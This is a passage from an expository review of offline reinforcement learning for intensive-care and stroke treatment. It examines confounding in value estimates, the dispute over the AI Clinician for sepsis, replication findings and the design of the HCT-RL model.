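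Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, extended such ranges to sequences of decisions with no fixed end. They demonstrated this on a small artificial grid, and Namkoong and colleagues used simulated patients. Neither result shows how wide the range would be for real intensive-care records.

Comfort care may be an easier case than these methods assume, because researchers could take code status from the MIMIC databases. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*, study factors that the records contain but a policy can't use once it is in operation. Analysts often drop such variables from the whole analysis, which biases the evaluation. Kim and colleagues restrict only the policy's inputs and estimate outcomes from the full history *h*:

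$$V(h)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,Q(h,a)$$

The policy π still chooses a dose *a* from the limited information *x*, but *Q* now distinguishes patients in comfort care from patients under full treatment. A death after treatment is withdrawn would no longer lower the estimated value of a small dose for a patient under full treatment.

The method needs data on every treatment for every kind of patient. Patients in comfort care almost never receive rising doses of norepinephrine, so the records can't show how they would respond. Survival is also the wrong measure of success for them. A more practical version might evaluate the policy only up to the first comfort-only order, though it would still need a rule for counting those patients' outcomes. Kim and colleagues tested their approach in simulations, and missing or late code-status entries would weaken it in practice.

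### An apparent gain in stroke care

A value estimate can mislead even without comfort care. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, used offline reinforcement learning to choose drugs that prevent blood clots after an ischaemic stroke, which is caused by a blocked artery. The main analysis covered 44,894 patients admitted to 20 large Korean hospitals from April 2018 onwards. The policy chose among six drug strategies during the acute phase and again at discharge.

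The reward depended mainly on the patient's disability after three months, measured on the modified Rankin Scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Rhee divided the score by 6 and made it negative, so that less disability earned a higher reward, then added a penalty for death and a bonus for a score of 0 or 1. The learned policy's value, as estimated by FQE, was 0.0069 higher than that of the doctors' decisions (*p* = 0.048). A further penalty for patients whose symptoms worsened within 72 hours raised the apparent gain to 0.0101 (*p* = 0.0002). This equals only about 0.06 of a point on the disability scale, but a reader could easily have taken the low *p*-value as strong evidence for the policy.

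Rhee suspected that the reward mostly reflected how ill patients were on arrival. To test this, Rhee trained a model to forecast each patient's three-month score without using treatment data, then subtracted the forecast from the actual score. The forecast explained 70% of the variation in actual scores.

Suppose one patient is forecast to end at 4 and ends at 3, while another is forecast to end at 1 and ends at 2. The original reward is higher for the second patient (−0.33 against −0.50), although she did worse than expected. After the subtraction, the first patient's reward is +0.17 and the second's is −0.17.

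With this adjustment, the gain over doctors fell from 0.0069 to 0.0033. When Rhee also adjusted the penalty for early worsening, the gain fell from 0.0101 to 0.0025 (*p* = 0.291), which is compatible with no improvement.

### Which part of the reward produced the gain

Rhee then adjusted the two parts of the reward separately, which gives four combinations. The value at the top right follows approximately from the average effects that Rhee reports:

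| | Original penalty for early worsening | Adjusted penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Original three-month outcome | +0.0101 | About +0.006 |
| Adjusted three-month outcome | −0.0065 | +0.0025 |

Adjusting only the three-month outcome lowered the estimate by 0.0167, to below the doctors' level. Adjusting the penalty as well raised it to 0.0025, leaving a net fall of 0.0076. Rhee therefore attributes 218.6% of the net fall to the three-month outcome. The share exceeds 100% because the two adjustments had opposite effects.

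Rhee calls it "reward-embedded confounding" when severity enters the estimate through the reward. The test subtracts a forecast made without reference to treatment. Because FQE compares the learned policy and the doctors on the same patients, this changes both true values by the same amount, so the true difference between them should stay the same. If the estimated difference changes a lot, the estimate must contain some error.

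However, besides subtracting the forecast, the adjusted reward left out the extra penalty for death and the bonus for a very good recovery, and Rhee appears to have trained a new policy for each reward. These changes could explain some of the fall. A cleaner test would keep one policy and the original reward, and subtract only the forecast.

Other checks in Rhee's study still support the main conclusion. Among 35,744 patients with a one-year outcome, an apparent gain of 0.0133 fell to −0.0004 after adjustment. A separate method without reinforcement learning estimated the effect of statins on the three-month outcome, and the same adjustment reduced that estimate by 75%. FQE was also much better than the learning method's own *Q*-values, which were 5 to 131 times as large in about 450 training runs.

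### What the E-value leaves out

Rhee also calculated an E-value, a common measure of how robust a result is to hidden confounding. It estimates how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both the treatment and the outcome to explain the result away. For a risk ratio *RR* above 1, the formula is

$$E=RR+\sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

A risk ratio of 2, for example, gives an E-value of 3.4. The apparent gain of 0.0101 had an E-value of 18.37, which would normally mean that only an extremely strong hidden factor could explain it. But the gain largely disappeared after Rhee adjusted for severity, most of which the registry had recorded. The E-value applies only to factors missing from the data, so it can't reveal a problem that comes from how the reward is defined.

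The figure of 18.37 is a poor illustration of this blind spot, because the calculation behind it is unusual. An E-value is calculated from a risk ratio, and a difference in policy value isn't one. Rhee divided the gain by its standard error and took the exponential of the result, which measures how certain the gain is more than how large it is. Depending on how many of the repeated estimates Rhee treated as independent, the same gain had an E-value of 18, 36 or 302. Rhee acknowledges that the conversion is non-standard and that the resulting E-value is probably too high. A more conventional calculation might have cast doubt on the gain immediately. If a gain this small corresponded to a risk ratio of 1.03, the E-value would be about 1.2, and a weak confounder would be enough to explain the gain.

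### How far the stroke result extends

The stroke data are a weak test of decisions over time. Between the two decision points, 98.3% of the recorded variables were practically unchanged, so the policy was close to making a single choice. Intensive-care patients, by contrast, can change within minutes, and a policy's early mistakes can affect many later blocks.

The adjustment may also have removed some real benefit. The forecasting model didn't receive the treatment as an input, but its other inputs partly revealed it, since doctors choose drugs according to the same characteristics that predict recovery. Rhee estimates that the adjustment removed at most 27% of any true effect. Correcting for a 27% loss would raise the gain from 0.0033 to about 0.0045, still under 3% of the smallest difference that would matter to patients.

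The *p*-values come from 15 repeated estimates on overlapping sets of patients, so they are less certain than they look. The study covers one registry of large hospitals that mostly follow guidelines. It leaves out about 4,900 patients who had no three-month score and whose strokes were more severe on average. Rhee works for a medical AI company, though the result does little to promote such products.

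The study shows that FQE can produce a small and apparently significant gain from a reward that largely reflects prognosis. It doesn't show that toxic mimicry occurs in stroke care, since it didn't examine withdrawal of treatment and only 1.7% of the patients died in hospital. Ren and Liao could check their own gap of 1.86 points in the same way, by forecasting each patient's return from admission data, subtracting the forecast, and running FQE again on their two existing models.

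### Checking whether recorded variables explain the doses

FQE can be reliable only if the recorded variables account for why patients received different doses. Spear and colleagues tested this on the sepsis data using a standard check in medical statistics called *covariate balance*.

In the table of deaths, doctors gave the vasopressor to 20% of the patients with milder illness and 80% of those with severe illness. The analyst weights each patient by 1 divided by the probability of the treatment they received. The 20 treated patients with milder illness then count as 100, and so do the 80 treated patients with severe illness. The same calculation turns the untreated group into 100 of each. Both groups are now half severe, so severity can no longer distort a comparison of their deaths. If the analyst had used the wrong probabilities, the groups would still differ in severity.

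For a sequence of doses, the analyst multiplies the probabilities from every block. If each recorded dose had a probability of 0.3, a patient's weight would reach about 2.6 billion after 18 blocks. With 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor in each block, there are 15,625 possible sequences after three blocks, so hardly any patients share the same one.

Spear and colleagues considered a variable balanced if the standardised difference between groups was below 0.25, a common threshold that the sepsis data did not meet. On test patients, weighting made the groups more alike for only the first two blocks, and less alike after that. When the researchers considered only the fluid dose, which has five possible classes, the improvement lasted for four blocks.

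Spear and colleagues found that two standard ways of controlling extreme weights made balance falsely appear to improve throughout the patient's stay. One method limits the largest weights. After enough blocks, nearly every patient reaches the limit and has the same weight, so the analyst is back to comparing unweighted groups. The other method rescales the weights by their average, which has a similar effect once very few patients share each sequence. A researcher who used either method could easily conclude that long treatment sequences were balanced when the check had stopped working.

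Spear and colleagues can't tell whether the poor balance reflects faults in the sepsis studies or noise in the balance check, because the weights become unstable in the same later blocks where balance gets worse. With few patients and very large weights, groups can look different by chance even if the model of the doctors' choices is correct.

A third possibility is that the design of the check produces some of the imbalance. Norepinephrine raises blood pressure, so patients who receive it should have higher pressure in the next block than similar patients who don't. The check compares later measurements between groups with different earlier doses, so it would count this treatment effect as imbalance. Some imbalance after the first block is therefore expected even in perfect data. A better check would compare patients who had received the same doses up to that point and differed only in the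 next one.

Good balance would not prove that hidden confounding was absent either. Spear and colleagues describe the balance check as a test for hidden confounding, but their argument includes the missing factor among the variables the analyst checks, and no one can check a factor that was not recorded. In the comfort-care example, weighting could balance lactate perfectly between patients on 0.30 and patients on zero while every comfort-care patient remained in the group on zero.

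For comfort care, researchers could get around this by using the code status recorded in the databases. They could leave it out of the model that predicts doses, then check whether comfort-only orders are equally common in the weighted groups. A large difference in the first few blocks, where the weights are still stable, would be direct evidence that the usual inputs don't account for withdrawal. Such a difference may be rare that early in a stay, so they would also need to start the comparison later, for example when a patient's lactate first reaches a severe level.

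## The dispute over the AI Clinician for sepsis

Matthieu Komorowski, Leo Celi and colleagues published the AI Clinician in 2018, and it became the model for much of the later work on sepsis. It searches for the doses that led to the best survival, whereas MedDT predicts what doctors did. Its estimated value was far higher than that of the doctors in the records. Critics argued that the estimate was misleading and that a system built this way would withhold treatment from patients who needed it. In a later replication, it recommended large doses for a patient who needed hardly any.

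### How the AI Clinician learns its doses

The developers took 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III and used 80% to build the model and 20% to choose between candidate versions. They then tested the chosen version on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive-care units, recorded in a database owned by Philips.

Each four-hour block has 48 variables. A clustering program sorted similar blocks into 750 groups, and each group became one state. For every state and each of the 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, the developers counted how often patients moved to each of the other states. They left out doses that doctors had rarely given in that state. The only reward was +100 for survival at 90 days or −100 for death. The test database had no 90-day outcomes, so there they used survival to hospital discharge.

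From these counts, the program calculates the value of each dose. Suppose that on dose A, 80% of patients in some state move to a state worth 60 and 20% to a state worth −50. With the discount factor of 0.99, dose A is worth 0.99 × (48 − 10), or about 38. If dose B leads to each of those states half the time, it is worth about 5, so the policy chooses A. Changing the dose in one state changes the value of the states that lead to it, so the program repeats the calculation until no dose changes.

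The developers built 500 versions, each with a different clustering, and kept the one whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence limit. On the test data, its median estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' treatment.

If stays averaged about 14 blocks, as they did in the MIMIC-III data, a value of 56.9 would correspond to a mortality of about 18%, close to the 16.4% of patients who died in hospital, and a value of 84.5 to about 2%. No fluid or vasopressor strategy in the trials described earlier came close to reducing mortality by that much, so the way the developers arrived at 84.5 deserves a close look.

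### Weighted importance sampling and the zero-drug policy

The developers estimated the policy's value with *weighted importance sampling*. This method gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy would have done, then averages their outcomes. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, give the standard formula:

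$$w_i=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad \hat V=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here *Gᵢ* is the total reward of patient *i*, and each fraction is the new policy's probability of choosing the recorded dose divided by the doctors' probability of choosing it. If the new policy always picks a single dose, any patient who ever received a different one has a weight of zero. The AI Clinician's developers avoided zero weights by giving the other 24 doses a combined probability of 1%. Even so, a mismatch in one block gives the patient less than a two-thousandth of the weight that a match would.

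The invented table of deaths at the start of this subject shows what can go wrong. In that table, 61 of the 200 patients died (30.5%). If nobody had received the drug, 10% of the milder patients and 60% of the severe ones would have died, or 35% overall. A policy of never giving the drug is therefore worse than real care. Importance sampling can give three different answers for it:

| Situation | Estimated mortality without the drug |
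|---|---|
| One decision, severity recorded | 35% |
| One decision, severity missing | 20% |
| Three decisions, severity recorded, no severe patient left untreated throughout | About 10% |

When the state includes severity, the 20 untreated severe patients get a weight of 5 each and represent all 100 severe patients, so the estimate is correct. When severity is missing, every untreated patient has the same weight. Most of them had milder illness, so never treating looks safer than the care patients actually received.

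The last row shows that recording severity isn't always enough. Suppose doctors make three treatment decisions, each time leaving 80% of the milder patients and 20% of the severe ones untreated. About 51 of the 100 milder patients will go untreated throughout, but on average fewer than one of the 100 severe patients will. Nearly half the time, no severe patient will, and the estimate will describe only milder patients.

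If one severe patient does go untreated throughout, that patient has a weight of 125, more than all 51 milder patients together. The estimated mortality is about 60% if this patient dies and 4% if they survive. A common warning sign is the *effective sample size*:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In this case it is about 3, although 52 patients contribute.

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* reports both problems in real sepsis data. Three of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote the paper, which appeared a few months before their system. Of 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average had a non-zero weight under a learned policy. Their stays averaged 3.7 blocks, compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common dose matched only 167 patients. Under one form of weighted importance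 sampling, a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors scored better than every other policy, including the doctors' own.

### The criticism by Jeter and colleagues

The developers of the AI Clinician also estimated the value of a policy of giving no drugs. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that this policy scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions of the model. A method that rates giving no drugs to patients with sepsis above real care is a poor basis for claiming that a new policy is better than doctors.

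Jeter and colleagues hadn't yet received the code, so they rebuilt the system from its published description. They used 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had all received both fluid and vasopressors, to make sure everyone had needed treatment. They also divided the data into one-hour blocks instead of four-hour ones. Mortality in this group was 40%. Their best policy had an estimated value of 40, which would correspond to a mortality of about 30%.

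They then compared the policy's recommendations with one patient's blood pressure. Between hours 20 and 35, the patient's mean arterial pressure was below 65 mmHg for much of the time, but the policy recommended no treatment. Although the policy had a high estimated value, it had apparently not learned that low blood pressure should be treated with fluid or a vasopressor.

Jeter and colleagues blame this partly on the scoring method, and conclude that the AI Clinician "does not get graded on the tough cases". Some patients die despite the best possible care. If 100 very sick patients all receive full treatment and 60 die, all 60 deaths count against the doctors. If the new policy would have given them no treatment, their weights are close to zero and their deaths hardly affect its score. A policy can therefore score well by disagreeing with doctors about the sickest patients and agreeing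 with them about stable patients who need no drugs.

They also argue that, because sicker patients get higher doses, the system learns to avoid treatments that often precede death.

Jeter and colleagues also object to the design. Because the only reward is survival, the system gets no credit for restoring blood pressure. Averaging data over four-hour blocks can also hide why a doctor acted. If a patient's pressure collapses and a vasopressor restores it within the same block, the average can look normal, and the record then seems to show a doctor giving the drug to someone with normal pressure. Only about a third of the patients in either database ever received a vasopressor. Jeter and colleagues consider the rest irrelevant to the system's purpose and say that including them makes a zero-drug policy look good.

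Jeter and colleagues incorrectly describe importance sampling as part of the AI Clinician's training. The system learned its doses from counts of patients moving between states, and its developers used importance sampling afterwards to choose among the 500 versions and estimate the value of the one chosen. The complaint about hard cases therefore applies mainly to the score of 84.5, though choosing the highest-scoring version could also favour policies that benefit from this flaw.

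### The developers' reply

A month later, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that Jeter and colleagues had tested a different model on a different group of patients. The 5,366 patients were a small fraction of the original data. Excluding everyone who didn't receive both drugs also removed one of the hardest decisions in medicine, whether to start a treatment at all. Faults in the re-created model are therefore not evidence that the original had them.

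Komorowski and colleagues also objected to drawing conclusions from a single "cherry-picked" patient. The patient's doctors had tolerated a blood pressure of about 50 mmHg for more than ten hours with little or no increase in the vasopressor. Komorowski and colleagues found this very unusual and suspected a reason outside the data, in which case the patient perhaps should have been excluded. For example, the doctors may have decided to limit treatment. If so, the case can't show how the policy treats a patient whose doctors are trying to save them.

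The developers agreed that the zero-drug policy's score came from the healthiest patients, since importance sampling discards anyone who received a drug. They denied that the AI Clinician benefited in the same way, arguing that it would then mostly recommend no fluid and no vasopressor, whereas it recommends vasopressors more often than doctors gave them. In the 2018 results, patients in the test data were on vasopressors 17% of the time and would have been on them 30% under the policy. Most of the policy's vasopressor recommendations were for low doses, combined with less fluid.

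This is strong evidence against the idea that the AI Clinician learned to do nothing. It doesn't rule out undertreatment of the sickest patients, because the 30% is an average over all patients. If doctors gave vasopressors in 170 of 1,000 blocks, a policy that stopped them in 50 blocks with severe shock and started them in 180 blocks with milder illness would also give them in 300 blocks, or 30%.

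The developers' answer about hard cases is less convincing. They write that importance sampling provides little information wherever the policy and the doctors disagree, whichever of them was right. That is true, but the doctors' score still includes every patient, while the policy's score comes mainly from those who happened to receive its doses. In theory, a few matching patients can stand in for the rest if they are given larger weights, but few patients match for a whole stay. If doctors chose the recommended dose half the time, independently in each block, only about 5 of the 79,073 test patients would match for 14 blocks. Real choices are less independent, but the patients most likely to match throughout are stable ones who need no drugs.

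In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues also defend using survival as the only reward. Trials had found no difference in mortality between blood pressure targets, and treatments that improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels have sometimes led to worse survival. A reward for normal pressure could therefore teach a policy to overtreat. They also dispute the claim that patients who never received a vasopressor didn't need one, because it assumes their doctors were right. They cite a randomised trial in which early norepinephrine improved control of shock. But early vasopressors didn't reduce deaths in the later CLOVERS trial, so the trial evidence doesn't support a large survival gain from starting them early.

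Komorowski and colleagues accept that four hours is a coarse interval and that their first model may have learned some wrong decisions. They had presented it as a proof of concept that needed testing on new patients, and they say it was far from ready for clinical use.

### Survival when doctors gave the recommended dose

The developers had a second reason to trust the policy. In the test data, mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors gave doses close to the recommended ones, and it rose as doses went further above or below the recommendation. A graph of mortality against this difference in dose is U-shaped, with its minimum at zero.

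Earlier in 2018, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* had shown that graphs of mortality against the gap between recommended and actual doses are weak evidence of a policy's quality. It compared these graphs for a learned policy, a random policy and a policy of never treating. All three had similar curves, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable. For the policy of never treating, the gap is just the dose the patient received, and sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often. The learned and random policies produce similar curves because most of their recommended doses are small compared with the highest doses in the data.

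Jeter and colleagues noted that the curves also differed between the databases. Giving up to 1.2 litres less fluid than recommended was associated with almost twice the mortality in MIMIC-III, but with no difference in mortality in the test data. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the MIMIC-III curve came from far fewer patients and that trials hadn't settled whether restricting fluid is harmful.

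They also acknowledged that the graph uses each patient's average gap, so a patient who received a litre too much and later a litre too little counts as a perfect match.

### Large doses for a stable patient

Ji and colleagues worked from the developers' own code, so their results are better evidence about the original AI Clinician than the results from Jeter and colleagues' re-creation. Their cohort had 20,090 admissions. They compared the model's predictions for individual patients with those patients' medical notes, a method they call *trajectory inspection*.

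The model can simulate a patient's stay by applying the dose recommended for the patient's current state, drawing the next state at random according to the recorded counts, and repeating until the simulated patient leaves or reaches 20 blocks. Ji and colleagues looked for states where the policy recommended much more treatment than doctors usually gave, and for patients whose simulated outcomes were much better than their real ones.

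One patient had just had heart bypass surgery. About 12 hours into her stay, scans showed fluid in her lungs. She recovered well. Her doctors soon took her off the ventilator and gave her drugs to remove excess fluid, and she went home five days after the operation. For her state at about 20 hours, the policy recommended 848 mL of fluid and a vasopressor dose of 0.13 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Doctors most often gave patients in that state 30 mL of fluid and no vasopressor. The recommended fluid could have worsened the buildup in her lungs.

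The recommendation was based on 6 of the 632 times this state occurred in the training data. All six patients survived, compared with 148 of the 161 (92%) who received the usual treatment. The model ranked the rare dose higher because it compares the two percentages without accounting for the number of patients in each group. But if the true chance of survival were 92% on either treatment, all six patients would still survive about 60% of the time. The developers' safeguard removed only doses seen fewer than five times, so it did not remove this one.

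The AI Clinician often recommended doses that doctors had rarely given to similar patients. Ji and colleagues examined the 100 patient states in which doctors had most rarely given the recommended dose. These states account for 26.2% of the training data. Each recommendation was based on an average of 6.4 observations, compared with 154.5 for the doctors' usual choice. Doctors usually gave no vasopressor in 99 of these states, but the AI Clinician recommended one in 87 of them, at a large dose in 49.

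Komorowski and colleagues had written in their reply that the system doesn't suggest decisions that doctors almost never made. They reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended dose. In the other 237, 5% or fewer had. The replication suggests that some of the extra vasopressor use they cited in the policy's defence came from doses supported by very little data.

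### How preprocessing taught the model early discharge

The simulated patients also left intensive care implausibly early. In two of the five simulations for the bypass patient, she left within four hours of receiving vasopressors. Doctors normally wean patients off these drugs and watch them for a while before discharging them. Among simulated stays that ended in discharge and survival, 52.8% ended with the patient still on a vasopressor, compared with 4.9% in the training data.

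Ji and colleagues trace part of the problem to the data preparation. The developers cut off every stay after 20 blocks, even if the patient was still in intensive care, and added a final step to "alive at 90 days" or "dead at 90 days". The model can't distinguish this artificial ending from a real discharge. It also doesn't account for how long a patient has been in intensive care, because its predictions depend only on the current state and dose.

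Suppose 100 patients stay in the same state for longer than 20 blocks. Cutting off their records after 20 blocks produces 2,000 blocks, 100 of which end with the patient leaving. The model learns that a patient in this state has a 5% chance of leaving in any block, including the first. In its simulations, 23% of patients leave within five blocks, although none of the real patients did.

Uncapped simulated stays in this example still average 20 blocks, the same as in the prepared data. The developers, Komorowski and colleagues, cited similar matches when Jeter and colleagues asked for evidence that the model fitted the data. They reported that 2.5 million simulated stays had an average length of 14.51 blocks, compared with 14.42 in the records, and a mortality of 22.47%, compared with 22.5%. Ji and colleagues point out that averages can match even when the distributions differ. The real lengths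 formed a hump, while the simulated stays were most often short and became steadily rarer as length increased.

The four-hour blocks probably contribute as well. Each row contains only the peak dose, so a patient who came off the drug in the first hour and left in the fourth would appear to leave while still on it.

The man with lung cancer described earlier, who moved to comfort care 12 days after his trajectory ended, shows how optimistic the model could be. In all five of his simulations, he received little fluid or vasopressor and was alive at 90 days. Neither fluid nor vasopressors could have treated the tumour. Ji and colleagues suggest that the model needs more information about underlying illness, because two patients with similar measurements can have very different prospects.

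### Copying withdrawal and avoiding treatments linked to death

The toxic mimicry that Ren and Liao describe and the fault that Jeter and colleagues describe can both lead to too little treatment for very sick patients. An imitation model lowers the dose because doctors lowered it for patients in comfort care, whereas a model trained to achieve good outcomes may lower it because many patients who received high doses died.

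*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* gives a clear example of avoidance. Learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high organ-failure scores. Most such patients in the data had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. Doctors had left hardly any of them untreated, so the algorithm had no evidence that withholding treatment would be worse, and the policies can't have copied this recommendation from doctors.

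Comfort-care records can even push the two kinds of model in opposite directions. Suppose 100 patients have the same recorded state. Doctors give 90 of them a vasopressor at 0.30, and 45 of those die. The other 10 are less ill in a way the data don't show, receive no vasopressor, and 2 die. Now add 10 comfort-care patients, who also receive none and all die:

| Records | Survival on 0.30 | Survival on no drug | Dose from imitation | Dose from seeking survival |
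|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without comfort care | 50% | 80% | 0.27 | 0 |
| With comfort care | 50% | 40% | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The extra deaths slightly lower the imitation model's dose. They raise the outcome-seeking model's dose from zero to 0.30, because stopping the drug now looks dangerous. Excluding patients whose treatment was probably withdrawn, as the AI Clinician's developers did, helps an imitation model but can make an outcome-seeking model more likely to withhold treatment. Many offline methods combine the two approaches, so the net effect on them is hard to predict.

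Both faults arise because the record captures only some of the reasons why the sickest patients receive different treatment, which *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) calls the field's core identification problem. The most important missing reason may be the decision to stop treatment when a model imitates clinicians, but it is usually how ill the patient was when a model is trained to maximize survival.

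In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) tried to correct for missing severity by changing how patients are sorted into states. Ordinary clustering gives every measurement similar importance, so it can put a patient in shock and a more stable patient in the same state. The untreated patients in that state have better outcomes, so the model learns to recommend too little treatment. Liu and colleagues first combined the measurements in ways that tracked treatment and outcome most closely, then clustered patients on the combinations. Patients with and without shock ended up in the same state less often, and when they did, their vasopressor doses were more alike.

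The new states only partly corrected the problem. The estimated value of giving no vasopressors and minimal fluid was still not significantly different from that of the doctors' treatment. Liu and colleagues calculated these values from their model, without importance sampling, so the selection of healthy patients that Komorowski and colleagues described can't be the only reason a zero-drug policy looks good. Missing information about the severity of patients' illness remains a likely cause.

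Undertreatment and overtreatment can also occur in the same policy. Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, trained neural networks to choose doses for 7,956 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III. For patients with low organ-failure scores, the networks recommended vasopressors 5 to 7 times as often as doctors gave them. For patients with high scores, doctors commonly gave the maximum dose of both drugs, but the networks rarely did. Lu and colleagues suspect that the networks hadn't correctly accounted for severity. Their system differs from the AI Clinician, but the result shows that Jeter and colleagues' worry about the sickest patients could hold even for a policy that uses vasopressors heavily on average.

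### How much the advice depends on design choices

Lu and colleagues also changed one design choice at a time and measured how the recommended doses shifted. None of the alternatives was obviously unreasonable:

| Change | Effect on recommended doses |
|---|---|
| Leave past treatment out of the state | Vasopressors at every time point; average doses roughly 1.6 to 1.8 times as high for vasopressors and 1.7 to 3.1 times for fluid |
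| Use four-hour blocks instead of one-hour blocks | Vasopressors recommended 40% more often |
| Reward long-term outcomes instead of short-term changes in the risk of death | High fluid doses more often, and less agreement between training runs |
| Use a different but similar network to summarise the patient's history | More frequent fluid |

Lu and colleagues explain that a patient who has already had a lot of fluid is less likely to benefit from more, and doctors are less likely to give it. A model without data on the earlier fluid therefore overestimates the benefit of the next dose. This matters for Ren and Liao's argument that a model is safer without data on past doses, because leaving those data out might reduce copying in one kind of model and cause overtreatment in another.

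Changing only the random seed also produced noticeably different vasopressor recommendations, although the policies' estimated values were similar, so the estimates gave no basis for preferring one policy to another. The AI Clinician's clustering is also sensitive to random starting points. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, repeating the clustering from different starting points gave policies that matched the original on only 26% of treatment choices with 100 states, and 14% with 200. The AI Clinician's developers chose the best of 500 clusterings, but a doctor can't tell from that choice how many of the other 499 would have led to the same advice.

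Sun and Tang tested the four-hour block, which most later studies had inherited from the AI Clinician, by comparing blocks of one, two, four and eight hours on the same MIMIC-III patients. One- and two-hour blocks gave the best and most stable results overall in one of their two training set-ups, but the pattern changed in the other. This supports Jeter and colleagues' complaint to some extent. But the comparison relies on importance sampling, which gets harder with shorter blocks because each record contains more decisions. An 80-hour record has 20 decisions with four-hour blocks and 80 with one-hour blocks. Sun and Tang capped the weights to keep the results comparable, which can bias the estimate.

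Better design may not help much if doctors treat similar patients in similar ways. In *How Consistent are Clinicians?*, Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024) trained models to predict how the severity of a patient's sepsis would change, with and without data on the doctors' actions. In their preliminary results, adding this data didn't significantly improve the predictions. They suggest that the treatments may vary too little for their effects to show up in the data. In that case, even a model with every relevant measurement would have trouble learning which dose works best.

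## Training methods meant to prevent the copying

HCT-RL passed the audit that MedDT failed. Ren and Liao attribute this to its training, which hides past doses, weights the records and estimates value cautiously. They argue that this combination suppresses the pattern left by comfort care. However, the record weights usually increase the influence of treatment withdrawal. The training also counts non-zero doses 21 times as heavily as zero doses, which alone could produce the good audit results.

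### The parts of HCT-RL

HCT-RL begins with an encoder, a transformer that condenses up to 24 hours of recorded states into a summary *z*. The encoder doesn't receive past doses, but its inputs may reflect them. Ren and Liao don't list their 44 state variables. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) also used 44 variables from MIMIC-III, including the patient's fluid balance and organ-failure score. If HCT-RL has the same inputs, it can partly infer both treatments.

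Four smaller networks work from the summary. One estimates how likely clinicians were to give the recorded dose *a*, written β̂(*a* | *z*). Ren and Liao turn this likelihood into a weight:

$$w=\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{1}{\hat\beta(a\mid z)},\ 0.1,\ 10\right)$$

Clipping raises any weight below 0.1 to 0.1 and lowers any weight above 10 to 10. Every weight is then divided by the average weight.

The *critic* estimates *Q*, the total future reward of a dose. Its training minimizes

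$$L_{\text{critic}}=\mathbb{E}\left[w\,(Q(z,a)-y)^2\right]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sum_{\tilde a}e^{Q(z,\tilde a)}-Q(z,a)\right]$$

The target *y* is the reward in the current block plus the discounted value of the dose HCT-RL would give in the next block. The second term comes from conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2020. This term compares the recorded dose with other doses *ã*, some random and some from HCT-RL's current policy. Ren and Liao set α to 1.

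The *actor* recommends the dose *â*, and a decoder predicts the patient's next state *ŝ′*. Their joint training minimizes

$$L_{\text{actor}}=-\mathbb{E}[Q(z,\hat a)]+2.5\,\mathbb{E}\left[(1+20\cdot\mathbf{1}[a>0.01])\,\lVert\hat a-a\rVert^2\right]+10\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\hat s'-s'\rVert^2\right]$$

The first term favours doses that the critic rates highly. The second is the imitation term, in which **1**[*a* > 0.01] equals 1 if the recorded dose was above 0.01 and 0 otherwise. The third penalises errors in the predicted next state.

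According to Ren and Liao, predicting the next state makes the encoder learn how patients' bodies behave, so it relies less on shortcuts. But an encoder that predicts decline well may also become good at recognising dying patients, and the imitation term could then make the policy copy those patients' doses more exactly.

### Whether the weights suppress withdrawal

Ren and Liao say the weights reduce the influence of frequent actions that reflect treatment conventions, including palliative withdrawal. Each weight is one divided by the action's likelihood, so it reduces the influence of frequent actions but raises that of rare ones. The claim therefore holds for withdrawal only if withdrawal is common among patients with similar records.

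Suppose that clinicians either continue a vasopressor or withdraw it, and that the likelihoods are simple probabilities. If they withdraw it in 5% of cases, the weight for withdrawal would be 20, which the cap reduces to 10. The weight for continuing is about 1.05. Withdrawal then has 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 of a total of 1.5, or a third. The same calculation for other frequencies gives:

| Withdrawal's share of the records | Weight for withdrawal | Weight for continuing | Withdrawal's share of the total weight |
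|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 1.01 | 9% |
| 5% | 10 | 1.05 | 33% |
| 40% | 2.5 | 1.67 | 50% |
| 80% | 1.25 | 5 | 50% |

The weights reduce withdrawal's influence only where it makes up more than half of the recorded actions. That could happen among very sick patients who are already off the drug. But HCT-RL's inputs don't include past doses, so it groups these patients with others still on the drug, which makes withdrawal less likely to be the majority action.

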